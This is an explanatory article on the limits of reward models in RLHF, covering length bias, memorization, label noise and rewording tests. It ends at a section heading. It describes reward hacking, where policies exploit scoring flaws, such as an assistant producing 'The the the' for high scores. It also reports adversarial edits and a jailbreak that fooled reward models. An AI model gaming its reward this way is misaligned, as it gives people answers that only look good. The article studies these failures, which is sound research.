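# Reward models with a weak grasp of language as a limit on reinforcement learning from human feedback

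## How a reward model stands in for human judgment, and why its grasp of language matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgments of their answers. People compare a few answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and its predictions then guide the language model's training. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, both in 2022, and most chatbot developers have since adopted some version of it.

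Reinforcement learning from human feedback exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In a game, the rules supply the reward, which is positive for a win and negative for a loss. Helpfulness has no such rule, and a crude substitute invites reward hacking, where a system raises the measured quantity without doing what its designers wanted. The alternative is to ask people to compare outputs and have a model work out the reward from the comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, traces this approach from Christiano's work on learning from preferences in 2017, through experiments on text by Ziegler (2019) and on summaries by Stiennon (2020), to InstructGPT.

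The reward model is also a language model and has the same weaknesses. If its scores depend more on an answer's length or polish than on its content, training will favor length and polish over content.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks, "I left cooked chicken on the counter overnight. Can I eat it if I reheat it?" The right answer is no, because some bacteria produce toxins that survive reheating.

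A pretrained model has learned only to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Given a question, it might answer, or it might continue with a second question, as a forum page would. In an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Developers therefore begin by training the model on example conversations. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers for this step. The resulting model is the first version of the policy, which is the reinforcement-learning term for whatever takes the actions,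 in this case writing the answers.

Next, the policy writes several answers to the chicken question. The first is no, because reheating does not destroy the toxins, and the chicken should be thrown out. The second is yes, as long as the meat is steaming all the way through. The third is three friendly paragraphs on kitchen hygiene that don't answer the question. A person then ranks the answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work, and they ranked between four and nine answers per prompt on some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with a record of which one the person preferred. Four answers yield six pairs, and nine yield 36.

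To build the reward model, engineers take a language model and replace its final layer, which picks the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the whole model so that the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. The Bradley–Terry model relates these scores to people's choices by converting the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. A difference of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of one gives about 73%. Only differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the answers their contractors had written had an average score of zero.

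In the last stage, the policy gets prompts with no human answers attached. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 of these rounds on about 31,000 distinct prompts, in about 500 batches of 512. No person graded those answers during training. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy and training a new reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did a little of this, but most of their comparisons came from the policy before reinforcement learning.

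### What the training maximizes

The usual way to write the goal of that last stage is:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, and $y$ is an answer. The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ stands for the probabilities it gives to all possible answers to $x$. The reward model's score is $r(x,y)$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, first over the answers the policy would write and then over the prompts, so the first term is the average score.

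The second term holds the policy back. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and the KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved away from it. To compute it, take each answer, divide the probability that the trained policy gives it by the probability that the frozen copy gives it, take the logarithm, and average over the trained policy's answers. The constant $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs. (For most of the InstructGPT models Ouyang and colleagues also added a third term that rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well, because some of its general language skills had slipped.)

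The penalty can be so small that a slight but consistent preference in the reward model outweighs it, even when the policy's writing has changed a great deal. InstructGPT used a $\beta$ of 0.02. If training has made the policy 22,000 times more likely than the frozen copy to give a particular answer, the penalty on that answer is 0.02 times the natural logarithm of 22,000, or about 0.2. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a score advantage of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% preference, compared with 50% for no advantage.

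Developers include the penalty because reward models are imperfect. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Deciphered*, a critical survey of the method, that a policy trained without it may exploit flaws in the scores and produce nonsense, a form of over-optimization. But the penalty measures only distance from the frozen copy. If that copy was equally likely to tell the user to bin the chicken and to reheat it, a move toward either answer incurs the same penalty, so the policy learns to favor whichever answer scores higher. Developers can't simply raise the penalty, either. When the InstructGPT team raised $\beta$ to 2.0 on their smallest model, a hundred times the normal setting, the reward dropped significantly.

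### The worry

During the reinforcement-learning stage, all the feedback about quality comes from the reward model. If its grasp of language is too weak for its scores to reflect what an answer says, training will push the policy toward whatever the scores do track, and no one who understands the answers is there to correct the scores.

For InstructGPT, people and the reward model judged similar numbers of answers. People ranked four to nine answers on each of 33,000 prompts, or between 132,000 and 297,000 in total, and the reward model scored 256,000. The difficulty was that people mostly ranked answers from an early policy, while the reward model had to score answers from a policy that kept changing in response to its scores.

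Chaudhari and colleagues describe the coverage of human feedback with two ratios: the share of all possible prompts that received feedback and, for those prompts, the share of all possible answers that did. Both are tiny. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word-pieces, the size that Meta's early Llama models used, there are more than $10^{450}$ different strings of 100 pieces. Many different scoring functions fit the human comparisons perfectly, and almost all of them are wrong on other prompts or answers. Which one training produces depends on how the reward model generalizes, and a grasp of language would help it generalize correctly. A model that represents "throw it out" and "bin it" as the same advice needs a human judgment on only one of them.

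The worry has no single founding paper, but the plainest well-known statement of something close to it is an August 2024 post by Andrej Karpathy, one of the founders of OpenAI, titled *RLHF is just barely RL*. He called the reward model "just a vibe check", words that Willison (2024) excerpted on his weblog on 8 August. Karpathy complained that the score measures what tends to please raters, which is different from solving the problem. He thought it much worse that the policy soon finds worthless answers that score extremely well. In his example, an assistant starts answering many prompts with "The the the the the the", which the reward model for some reason rates as excellent. He wrote that adding such cases to the training data doesn't fix the problem, since the policy finds others. Karpathy argued from experience and gave no measurements, but because no rater ever preferred that answer,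 its high score is hard to square with a reward model that follows meaning.

Later in the same post, Karpathy wrote that RLHF can discourage a model from inventing facts if the reward model is "a strong enough model to catch the LLM making stuff up". A reward model too weak to detect an invented fact gives it the same score as a real one, and may give it a higher score if the invention makes the answer look fuller. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do not seem to have changed his mind about reward signals, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*.

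Errors and disagreements among human raters can cause problems that look like a reward model's weak grasp of language, but a better grasp of language would fix neither. Chaudhari and colleagues recount a 2019 case in which a model meant to summarize documents mostly copied out whole lines, which later researchers traced to poor feedback from the raters. Trained on the same feedback, a reward model with a perfect command of English would also have learned to favor copying. Raters also disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a single score per answer averages over such differences, so it may match no actual person's preferences. Even if the raters were careful and all agreed, a reward model could still miss the word "not".

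The three are harder to separate in practice. When a reward model gives the longer of two answers a higher score, it may have failed to understand the text, or it may have correctly predicted that tired raters favour long answers. Finding out which requires comparing its scores with people's judgments of the same pair. *It Takes Two* (2024) adds another kind of mismatch, between the reward model and the particular policy it trains, which is separate from the mismatch between the reward model and human values.

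A reward model's weak grasp of language matters for only part of training, because by 2026 RLHF had become one part of a longer sequence. Lambert's book divides this later training into imitation of good examples, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to, say, a mathematics problem. When a program can check the answer, training doesn't depend on a reward model's grasp of language. The recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, relied mostly on such checks and used reward models only at the end, for general requests. Those requests include advice about leftovers and most summaries, letters and explanations.

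### Why the size of the reward model came into it

The largest InstructGPT policy had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, while the reward model had 6 billion. Two years later, Chaudhari and colleagues described the reward model as "usually much smaller than the language model". A weaker model was therefore scoring the output of a stronger one, which raised the question of whether the reward model had a good enough grasp of language to judge that output.

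The InstructGPT paper gives mostly practical reasons for using a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 175-billion-parameter one. The larger model might have predicted human choices better, but it would have needed far more computing power and its training was less stable. Stability mattered because the team also used the reward model as the starting point for another component, which estimates during training how much reward to expect. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models also led to policies that were just as strong. The team then used one reward model for all three sizes of policy, which made the policies easier to compare. That reward model was smaller than the largest policy but more than four times the size of the smallest, which had 1.3 billion parameters.

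The same paper reports standard language test scores for GPT-3, the family that both the 175-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter models come from. One test asks which person a pronoun refers to, in sentences such as "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry." After seeing some worked examples, the 6-billion model got 65.4% right and the 175-billion model 79.8%. On choosing a sensible continuation of a short scene, with no worked examples, they scored 67.3% and 78.1%. But the smaller model was better at judging whether a conclusion follows from a passage, with 61.7% against 56.3%. The gap was larger in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), which had models of the GPT-3 family remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. A version with about 6.7 billion parameters succeeded 8.7% of the time, and the largest version 38.5%.

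These figures make the worry reasonable but don't prove it. They come from GPT-3 before any preference training, whereas the InstructGPT reward model had extra training on nine public language datasets. The offensive-words task also involves rewriting a sentence, which is harder for a model than scoring one.

The same experiment also produced evidence on the other side. When the team trained reward models on four-fifths of their contractors and tested them on the rest, the models predicted the unseen contractors' choices 69.6% of the time. They reached 72.4% for contractors whose choices they had trained on, which is almost exactly how often contractors agreed with one another. The small reward model therefore had little room left to improve on ordinary pairs. This result doesn't show how well it judged the stranger answers that turn up during reinforcement learning. On that question, Chaudhari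 and colleagues cite 2022 work by Anthropic, which found that smaller reward models were less robust and that scores became less trustworthy as they rose.

A reward model need not be smaller than the policy it trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a 27-billion-parameter reward model to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, though the paper acknowledges that much of the gain may come from a stronger model teaching a weaker one. This one small experiment is little evidence of what the large laboratories do, and they do not publish full details of their training. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained that developers had historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously, even though the finished chatbots got heavy scrutiny. In the method's first years, outsiders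 therefore had few ways to check whether a weak grasp of language in reward models was limiting the results.

### Understanding as something to test

"Understanding" is a vague word, but for this purpose it can be defined by behaviour that researchers can check. Five tests cover most of what a reward model needs to do, and the chicken question can serve as the example for all of them.

1. Scores hold when only the wording changes. "Throw it out" and "put it in the bin" should earn about the same, and so should one answer set out as a paragraph or as bullet points.
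2. Scores move when the meaning changes. Delete "not" from "reheating does not destroy the toxins" and the answer becomes dangerous. The score should fall, although only one word has gone.
3. Scores depend on the question. The advice to throw the chicken out is right for meat that sat on the counter and wrong for meat that spent the night in the freezer. A reward model that gives the same text the same score under both questions is grading prose.
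4. The scorer can tell a right answer from a wrong one, even when both are fluent and on topic. This takes knowledge as well as reading.
5. All of this survives training against the score. The first four tests use texts that somebody has already written. During reinforcement learning the policy in effect searches for answers that score well, including answers that no test-writer would have thought of.

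The fifth test takes the most work, because it requires training a policy and having people review its outputs. No easier substitute is known. The common measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of preference pairs that it ranks the way people did, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points to several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not yield better policies. So a reward model could do well on the first four tests and still produce a poor policy.

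Some philosophers and linguists would object to using the word "understanding" at all. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, because meaning links words to what speakers intend to communicate, which lies outside the text. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps the undersea cable between two stranded islanders, learns the patterns in their messages, and passes for one of them until the other, facing an angry bear, asks for help that requires knowing what sticks and bears are. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that training on human feedback can supply the missing link. If people favour accurate answers, training selects internal states for how well they track the world, which is a standard outside the text. This reply applies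 directly to reward models, which learn from human choices, though a choice between two answers carries very little information about why the person made it. The tests can be run without settling this dispute. Each one compares scores on texts whose relation to each other people already know, and a score that rises when "not" is removed is a defect on either view. Someone who agrees with Bender and Koller can regard every pass as mimicry and still use the tests to find where it fails.

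### Why judging might be the easier job

The main reason to think a modest reward model can work is that judging is often easier than writing. Karpathy complained about RLHF but thought it worth doing, and this was his favourite explanation. An average person would struggle to write a poem about paperclips but could pick a good one from a few candidates. Many people who could not write good examples for a model can therefore still compare its answers.

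His point is about people, and it applies to the reward model only if scoring is also easier than writing for a machine. Chaudhari and colleagues report that the method rests on this premise. As the human data grows, a reward model's errors on new material are expected to shrink faster than the policy's, because predicting a choice is a simpler learning problem than composing a text. InstructGPT gives this some support. After training with a reward model one twenty-ninth its size, the 175-billion-parameter model produced answers that contractors preferred to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time. Part of that gain came from the human-written examples in the first step, but the result still suggests that a small reward model can be useful to a large policy.

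How widely the argument applies depends on what makes an answer good. Anyone who can follow English can see that three paragraphs on kitchen hygiene don't answer the question about the chicken. But choosing between "no, the toxins survive" and "yes, if it is steaming hot" requires the same fact about bacteria that the writer needed. On questions like that, the judge may have very little advantage over the writer.

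## What a reward model learns from comparisons

InstructGPT's reward model is a scalar reward model, meaning that it outputs a single number. This is still the standard design, although some newer reward models write an assessment before they give a score. A scalar reward model can have a good grasp of language and still give scores that are unaffected by much of what an answer says, because of how it produces the number and what it can learn from the comparisons.

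### From text to one number

The reward model takes the question about the chicken and one of the answers as a single string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Layer by layer, it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. A token's vector can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so only the last vector, usually that of a marker for the end of the answer, can reflect the whole text. The model computes the answer's score from that vector alone.

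The last step is simple arithmetic. In the notation of Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, slightly simplified, it is

$$r(x,y) = z^{\top} w$$

where $z$ is the final vector and $w$ is a list of weights of the same length. The model multiplies each number in $z$ by its weight and adds up the results. Even in a small language model, $z$ has around two thousand entries, and all of them collapse into one score.

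Suppose one entry in the vector tracked the answer's length and another tracked whether its advice was safe. If the second entry had a weight near zero, the score would barely reflect the difference in safety between "throw it out" and "reheat it", even though the vector captured it. Real vectors don't separate properties this neatly. Training also adjusts the whole network along with the weights, so it can strengthen a faint distinction, but only where that lowers the training loss.

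Standard training ignores every output of a reward model except the last, so its earlier outputs can be poor guides to which answer is better. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Alex Nikulkov of Meta (2026) trained a standard reward model from Qwen3 8B, an open language model. Its scores at the final token picked the preferred answer 90.3% of the time, but its outputs halfway through the answers did so only 52.0% of the time, barely better than chance. Nikulkov then added terms to the loss that pull the earlier outputs toward the final score. With the same data and architecture, halfway accuracy rose to 74.3%, and final accuracy hardly changed. The first half of an answer therefore contained useful evidence, but the standard loss had not trained the model to reflect it in its output at that point.

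### The loss

For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the Bradley–Terry probability and the loss are

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln p$$

If "throw it out" scores 2.0 and "reheat it" scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0, so $p$ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, $p$ would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs. The push on the gap between two scores is proportional to $1-p$, so a pair in the wrong order gets a stronger push than a pair in the right order. The push never reaches zero, so widening a correct gap from 1 to 3 still cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.05.

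### Any feature that predicts the winner will do

A preference pair records which answer the rater chose but not why. The rater may have chosen "throw it out" because it is true, because it is short or because it opens with a clear "no". The loss is the same in every case, so the reward model can lower it by giving higher scores for any feature that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones.

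Take a collection of pairs in which the longer answer wins 70% of the time, and a scorer that can detect only which answer is longer. It gives the longer answer a bonus of $w$ and the shorter one nothing. Its average loss is

$$-0.7\ln\sigma(w) - 0.3\ln\big(1-\sigma(w)\big)$$

where $\sigma(w)=1/(1+e^{-w})$ is the probability that it gives to the longer answer. The loss is lowest when that probability is 0.7, which makes $w = \ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. This scorer reads nothing, yet it ranks 70% of the pairs correctly. Its average loss is 0.61, against 0.69 for a scorer that gives every answer the same number.

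A real reward model can use much more than length, and how far it relies on length depends partly on how well it can detect what the raters cared about. Suppose the raters in this collection always chose the correct answer, which happened to be the longer one in 70% of pairs. Suppose also that the reward model can identify the correct answer 80% of the time, and that its mistakes are unrelated to length. The scoring rule with the lowest loss then gives a bonus of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ for seeming correct and a bonus of 0.85 for being longer, so a shorter answer that seems correct scores higher than a longer one that seems wrong. If the model can identify the correct answer only 65% of the time, the bonus for seeming correct falls to 0.62 while the bonus for length stays at 0.85, and the longer answer scores higher even when it seems wrong.

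So a weak grasp of language does make a shortcut more powerful, but improving the model's grasp doesn't remove the shortcut. In this example, the length bonus stays at 0.85 as long as the model makes any mistakes about correctness, and when the model rates two answers as equally correct, the longer one gets the full bonus.

### Length in real preference data

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on three sets of preference pairs, using reward models built on Llama 7B. The imbalance was milder than in the example above, but the reward models' scores still followed length closely.

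| Collection | Source of the preferences | Longer answer wins | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters, general questions | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes, technical questions | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Model-generated, conversations | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, a reward model with 7 billion parameters was less than six percentage points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

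To find out how a slight imbalance could produce such a strong correlation, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the two scores in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the gap was wide, the longer answer usually had the higher score, including in most of the pairs that the model got confidently wrong. A fairly small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer was the preferred one, seems to have had an outsized effect on the scores.

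They then dropped the learned reward model and trained policies with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the length-trained policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the learned scores. On the other two collections, the length-only reward did one percentage point better than the learned one. The judges were language models and may have favored length, but that can't fully explain the results. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the WebGPT answers were longer than the length-trained policy's but won only 48% of the time.

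To make reward models rely less on length, Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which the losing answer had been written for a different question. Reading the question helps much more than length in choosing between such answers. On WebGPT, the correlation with length fell from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy rose by a point. The original model could therefore have relied less on length, but its training pairs had not required it to. Balancing the data so that long and short answers won equally often worked less well. It cut accuracy on WebGPT to 52.6%, close to chance, and left most of the correlation in place on RLCD.

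### What reward models memorize

More recent work suggests that these habits persist. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) tried to separate the general rules a reward model learns from what it memorizes about particular pairs. They used two collections of conversations in which people from varied backgrounds rated chatbot answers. PRISM supplied about 58,000 pairs, with answers from 21 language models, and Community Alignment supplied 137,000, with every answer from the same model.

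For each collection they trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets, arranged so that every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. This allowed them to calculate counterfactual memorization for each pair:

$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair in training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair not in training data}\big]$$

Here $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that the model gives to the answer the person chose. If $p$ averages 0.95 for models that trained on a pair and 0.40 for models that did not, the pair's memorization is 0.55, and general rules alone would have ranked the two answers wrongly. If both averages are 0.95, the memorization is zero, because the models didn't need to train on that pair to predict the person's choice.

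One general rule the models learned was to prefer longer answers. On unfamiliar pairs they did well when the person had chosen the longer or more complex answer, and badly when the person had chosen the shorter one. They got these exceptions right mainly after training on them. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs included many in which the preferred answer was very brief, sometimes a single word. The models also generalized readily to answers that did what the user asked, but had to memorize the cases where people preferred a refusal. Such a model is likely to misjudge a pair in which people preferred a curt answer like "No, throw it out", unless it has seen that pair before.

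The reward models also learned patterns that came from how the data was collected. In PRISM, the identity of the chatbot that wrote an answer was the strongest predictor of how the reward models behaved, although they could detect it only through style. This shortcut partly works because people did like some chatbots better than others, but it stops being useful once a policy can copy a popular chatbot's style without its substance. In Community Alignment, which has no such differences between chatbots, the reward models memorized the preferences of users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in those users' English or choice of topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

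Being in the training data helped most with pairs where people strongly preferred one answer. Ideally, a reward model would learn rules for these obvious pairs and memorize the hard ones. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the obvious pairs offer a safe way to lower the loss, because the model already scores the preferred answer higher and can keep widening the gap. On PRISM, the training loss partly explains the pattern, since it took the strength of each preference into account. But the pattern also appeared on Community Alignment, where the models had no direct access to that information.

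The main runs used a model with 1 billion parameters. A more limited check with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family gave closely matching results, but the largest reward models are much bigger. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on new pairs peaked after one, so their models probably memorized more than a developer's models would. The links between features and memorization are statistical associations, because the researchers did not alter the answers to see how scores would change.

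### Pairs that reward models score against their labels

A reward model can also fail to reproduce the comparisons it trained on. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on a widely used collection of comparisons from Anthropic and averaged their scores. In about a quarter of the training pairs, the rejected answer had the higher average score.

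Much of this looks like bad labeling. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowd workers who labeled the comparisons only about 63% of the time. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the human label on only 16.4% of the 500 pairs where the reward models disagreed with that label most strongly, compared with 95.6% of the 500 where they agreed most strongly. Reversing the labels on the most doubtful fifth of the training data improved the reward model's accuracy on new pairs. But when Wang and colleagues trained a model on only the most clear-cut tenth, its training loss quickly fell to zero while its loss on new pairs rose, which they attributed to the model learning surface patterns.

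*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same share of disagreement, 26%, on the same collection for a different and much smaller reward model, with 435 million parameters. The paper also compares this model with an earlier version that had not yet trained on Anthropic's data. Both versions disagreed with the human label on 18% of pairs. On another 8% of pairs, the earlier version agreed with the label and the later one did not.

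The two groups of errors probably have different causes. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human labels on 86% of the pairs that both versions had ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both had ranked incorrectly, so the labels on many of the latter may be wrong. It agreed with the labels on 47% of the pairs that training had turned from right to wrong, and bad labels are a less convincing explanation for those. However, GPT-4 Turbo is itself a language model and may share some of the reward model's preferences.

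SEAL also gives some evidence that comparisons can teach a reward model about content as well as style. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, and estimated how much each feature added to the score. Before the reward model was trained on Anthropic's data, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, other features being equal. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, and the amount eloquence added fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Style still had some effect, since rewriting answers in a more positive tone made the reward model more likely to disagree with people.

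### What fills the gaps

Comparisons don't fully determine what scores a reward model should give, so other factors must settle the rest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed how much the comparisons leave undetermined. They pretrained five copies of T5, an early Google language model, that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of training text. From each copy they trained five reward models, giving 25 for each task and size. The 25 performed almost equally well on familiar data. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy at judging summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

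Given 16 new answers to the same prompt, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different ones as best more than half the time, at every size tested. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often. Reinforcement learning against one of the models increased the disagreement. Combining several reward models helped, especially when they came from different pretraining runs, but it couldn't correct errors they all shared. In one case, every model in the group gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

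The choice of base language model is a larger difference than the random seed, and it affects which answers a reward model prefers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with those built on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma to words about love and relationships. Of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, one ranked "Freedom" first and the other ranked "Love" first.

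Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, which still did not close the gap between either model and a third family, Qwen. The experiments cover mostly one-word answers, and the differences are moderate. But neither "love" nor "freedom" is a misreading of the question, so a better grasp of language would not decide between them. In the underlying language models, the difference tended to grow with model size.

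### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on preference pairs without first building a reward model, but it still learns one implicitly. For any reward $r$, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty gives each answer a probability of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives $r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\ln Z(x)$, so an answer's implicit score depends on how much more likely training has made it. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so the last term cancels and DPO can put the first term into the Bradley–Terry loss. The pairs and the form of the loss are the same as in standard reward model training, so if longer answers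 win 70% of the time, the policy can lower its loss by making long answers more likely. In Nikulkov's experiments, implicit reward models trained this way ranked 78% to 84% of pairs correctly, against 84% to 94% for standard reward models trained on the same data.

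## Whether scores stay the same when only the wording changes

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning can expose a reward model's reliance on a shortcut. Suppose a model scores "throw it out" above "reheat it" as advice about the chicken. If someone rewords both answers, the first is still better advice, so the model should still score it higher. Researchers reword thousands of pairs this way and count how often the ranking flips.

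Tests of rewording mostly compare rankings instead of raw scores, because few edits leave an answer exactly as good as it was. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, give the example of putting quotation marks around an answer. This keeps the meaning but makes the style worse, so a lower score could be fair. If both answers get the quotation marks, their scores should fall by about the same amount and the better answer should still rank higher. Raw scores are even harder to compare when the edit also changes the prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine how scores under one prompt should relate to scores under another.

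### Twenty-eight ways to reword a test

Wu and colleagues, at Meta and MIT, started from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark from 2024 with about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The top reward models ranked at least 95% of those pairs correctly. The researchers altered the pairs in 28 ways, which fall into three families:

- Nine use fixed templates. They add quotation marks, put spaces around punctuation, append a random web address or encode the prompt in a simple cipher.
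- Ten imitate the noise of real use, such as typos, speech recognition errors, translation into Spanish and back, and paraphrases written by Llama 3 70B.
- Nine target particular subjects: Python code, mathematics and harmful requests.

Paraphrasing a prompt and its answers should not change how a reward model ranks the answers. For example, one prompt reads "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The better answer is "Dolphin and shark." The worse one lists sharks, whales and dolphins, one more than the prompt asks for. The paraphrased prompt asks for two species that "inhabit the sea". The better answer becomes "Shark and dolphin", and the worse one still lists three animals, now after a remark about the variety of ocean life.

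The team tested ten reward models from the top of the RewardBench rankings in December 2024. Seven were scalar models with 3 billion to 27 billion parameters. The other three had 8 billion or 70 billion parameters and were generative models, which read both answers together and pick the better one. The table shows results for three of the ten, which give a fair idea of the range. Each cell gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly before and after the edit. The percentages before the edit differ because each edit applies to a different part of the benchmark.

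| Edit | Skywork Llama 8B (scalar) | InternLM2 20B (scalar) | Skywork Critic 70B (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added quotation marks | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 95 → 95 |
| Typos from neighboring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike characters | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Prompt in a cipher | 91 → 66 | 92 → 68 | 95 → 86 |
| Swapped formats in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
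| Misleading comments in code | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| Other answer's code pasted below | 93 → 15 | 96 → 39 | 99 → 49 |

Formatting explains the mathematics result. In RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong one puts it under a heading that reads "Answer", so a reward model could choose correctly without checking the mathematics. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the Skywork 8B model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, while InternLM2's did not fall. Across the models they tested, scores tended to fall for correct solutions and rise for wrong ones. A model that relied only on format would have fallen to zero accuracy, so the Skywork model must have used something else for most pairs.

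Some results were worse than guessing. The researchers added the comment "bad" after every line of the correct code and "good" after every line of the wrong code. Eight of the ten models then ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly, and one got only 10% right. When both answers got "bad" comments, accuracy moved by seven points or less for eight of the ten, so the comments alone were not the problem. In another test, the researchers pasted the wrong code below the correct code and vice versa. The pasted lines never run, because the program has already returned its result, but seven models still fell below 50%.

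Models were vulnerable regardless of size or type. One 70-billion-parameter generative model favored refusals of harmful requests 91% of the time, but only 8% of the time once the prompt included a well-known jailbreak, a text written to make chatbots break their rules. The rankings between models also changed. The scalar model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

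### When a changed ranking is reasonable

Many of these edits are unnatural, and some failures have little to do with a grasp of language. Replacing a Latin "e" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter changes the tokens the reward model receives, though a human reader sees no difference. A model that fails to decode a cipher may still judge plain English well. A jailbreak changes what the user is asking for, so whether a refusal is still the better answer depends on the developer's rules.

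Other edits can change the meaning. In one example from the benchmark, speech recognition turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". Paraphrasing may also remove a real difference between two answers if one was better partly because it was better written and the same language model rewrites both. Wu and colleagues did only small manual checks of whether the rewritten texts kept their meaning, so it isn't clear how much of the 8 to 16 points that the three models lost on paraphrases came from errors by the models rather than from changes in the texts.

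The swapped formats are stronger evidence because both formats are ordinary, the reasoning in each solution stays the same, and 76 degrees is still the right answer. The misleading comments are less natural, but a reader who could follow the code would ignore them.

### The same answer in another language

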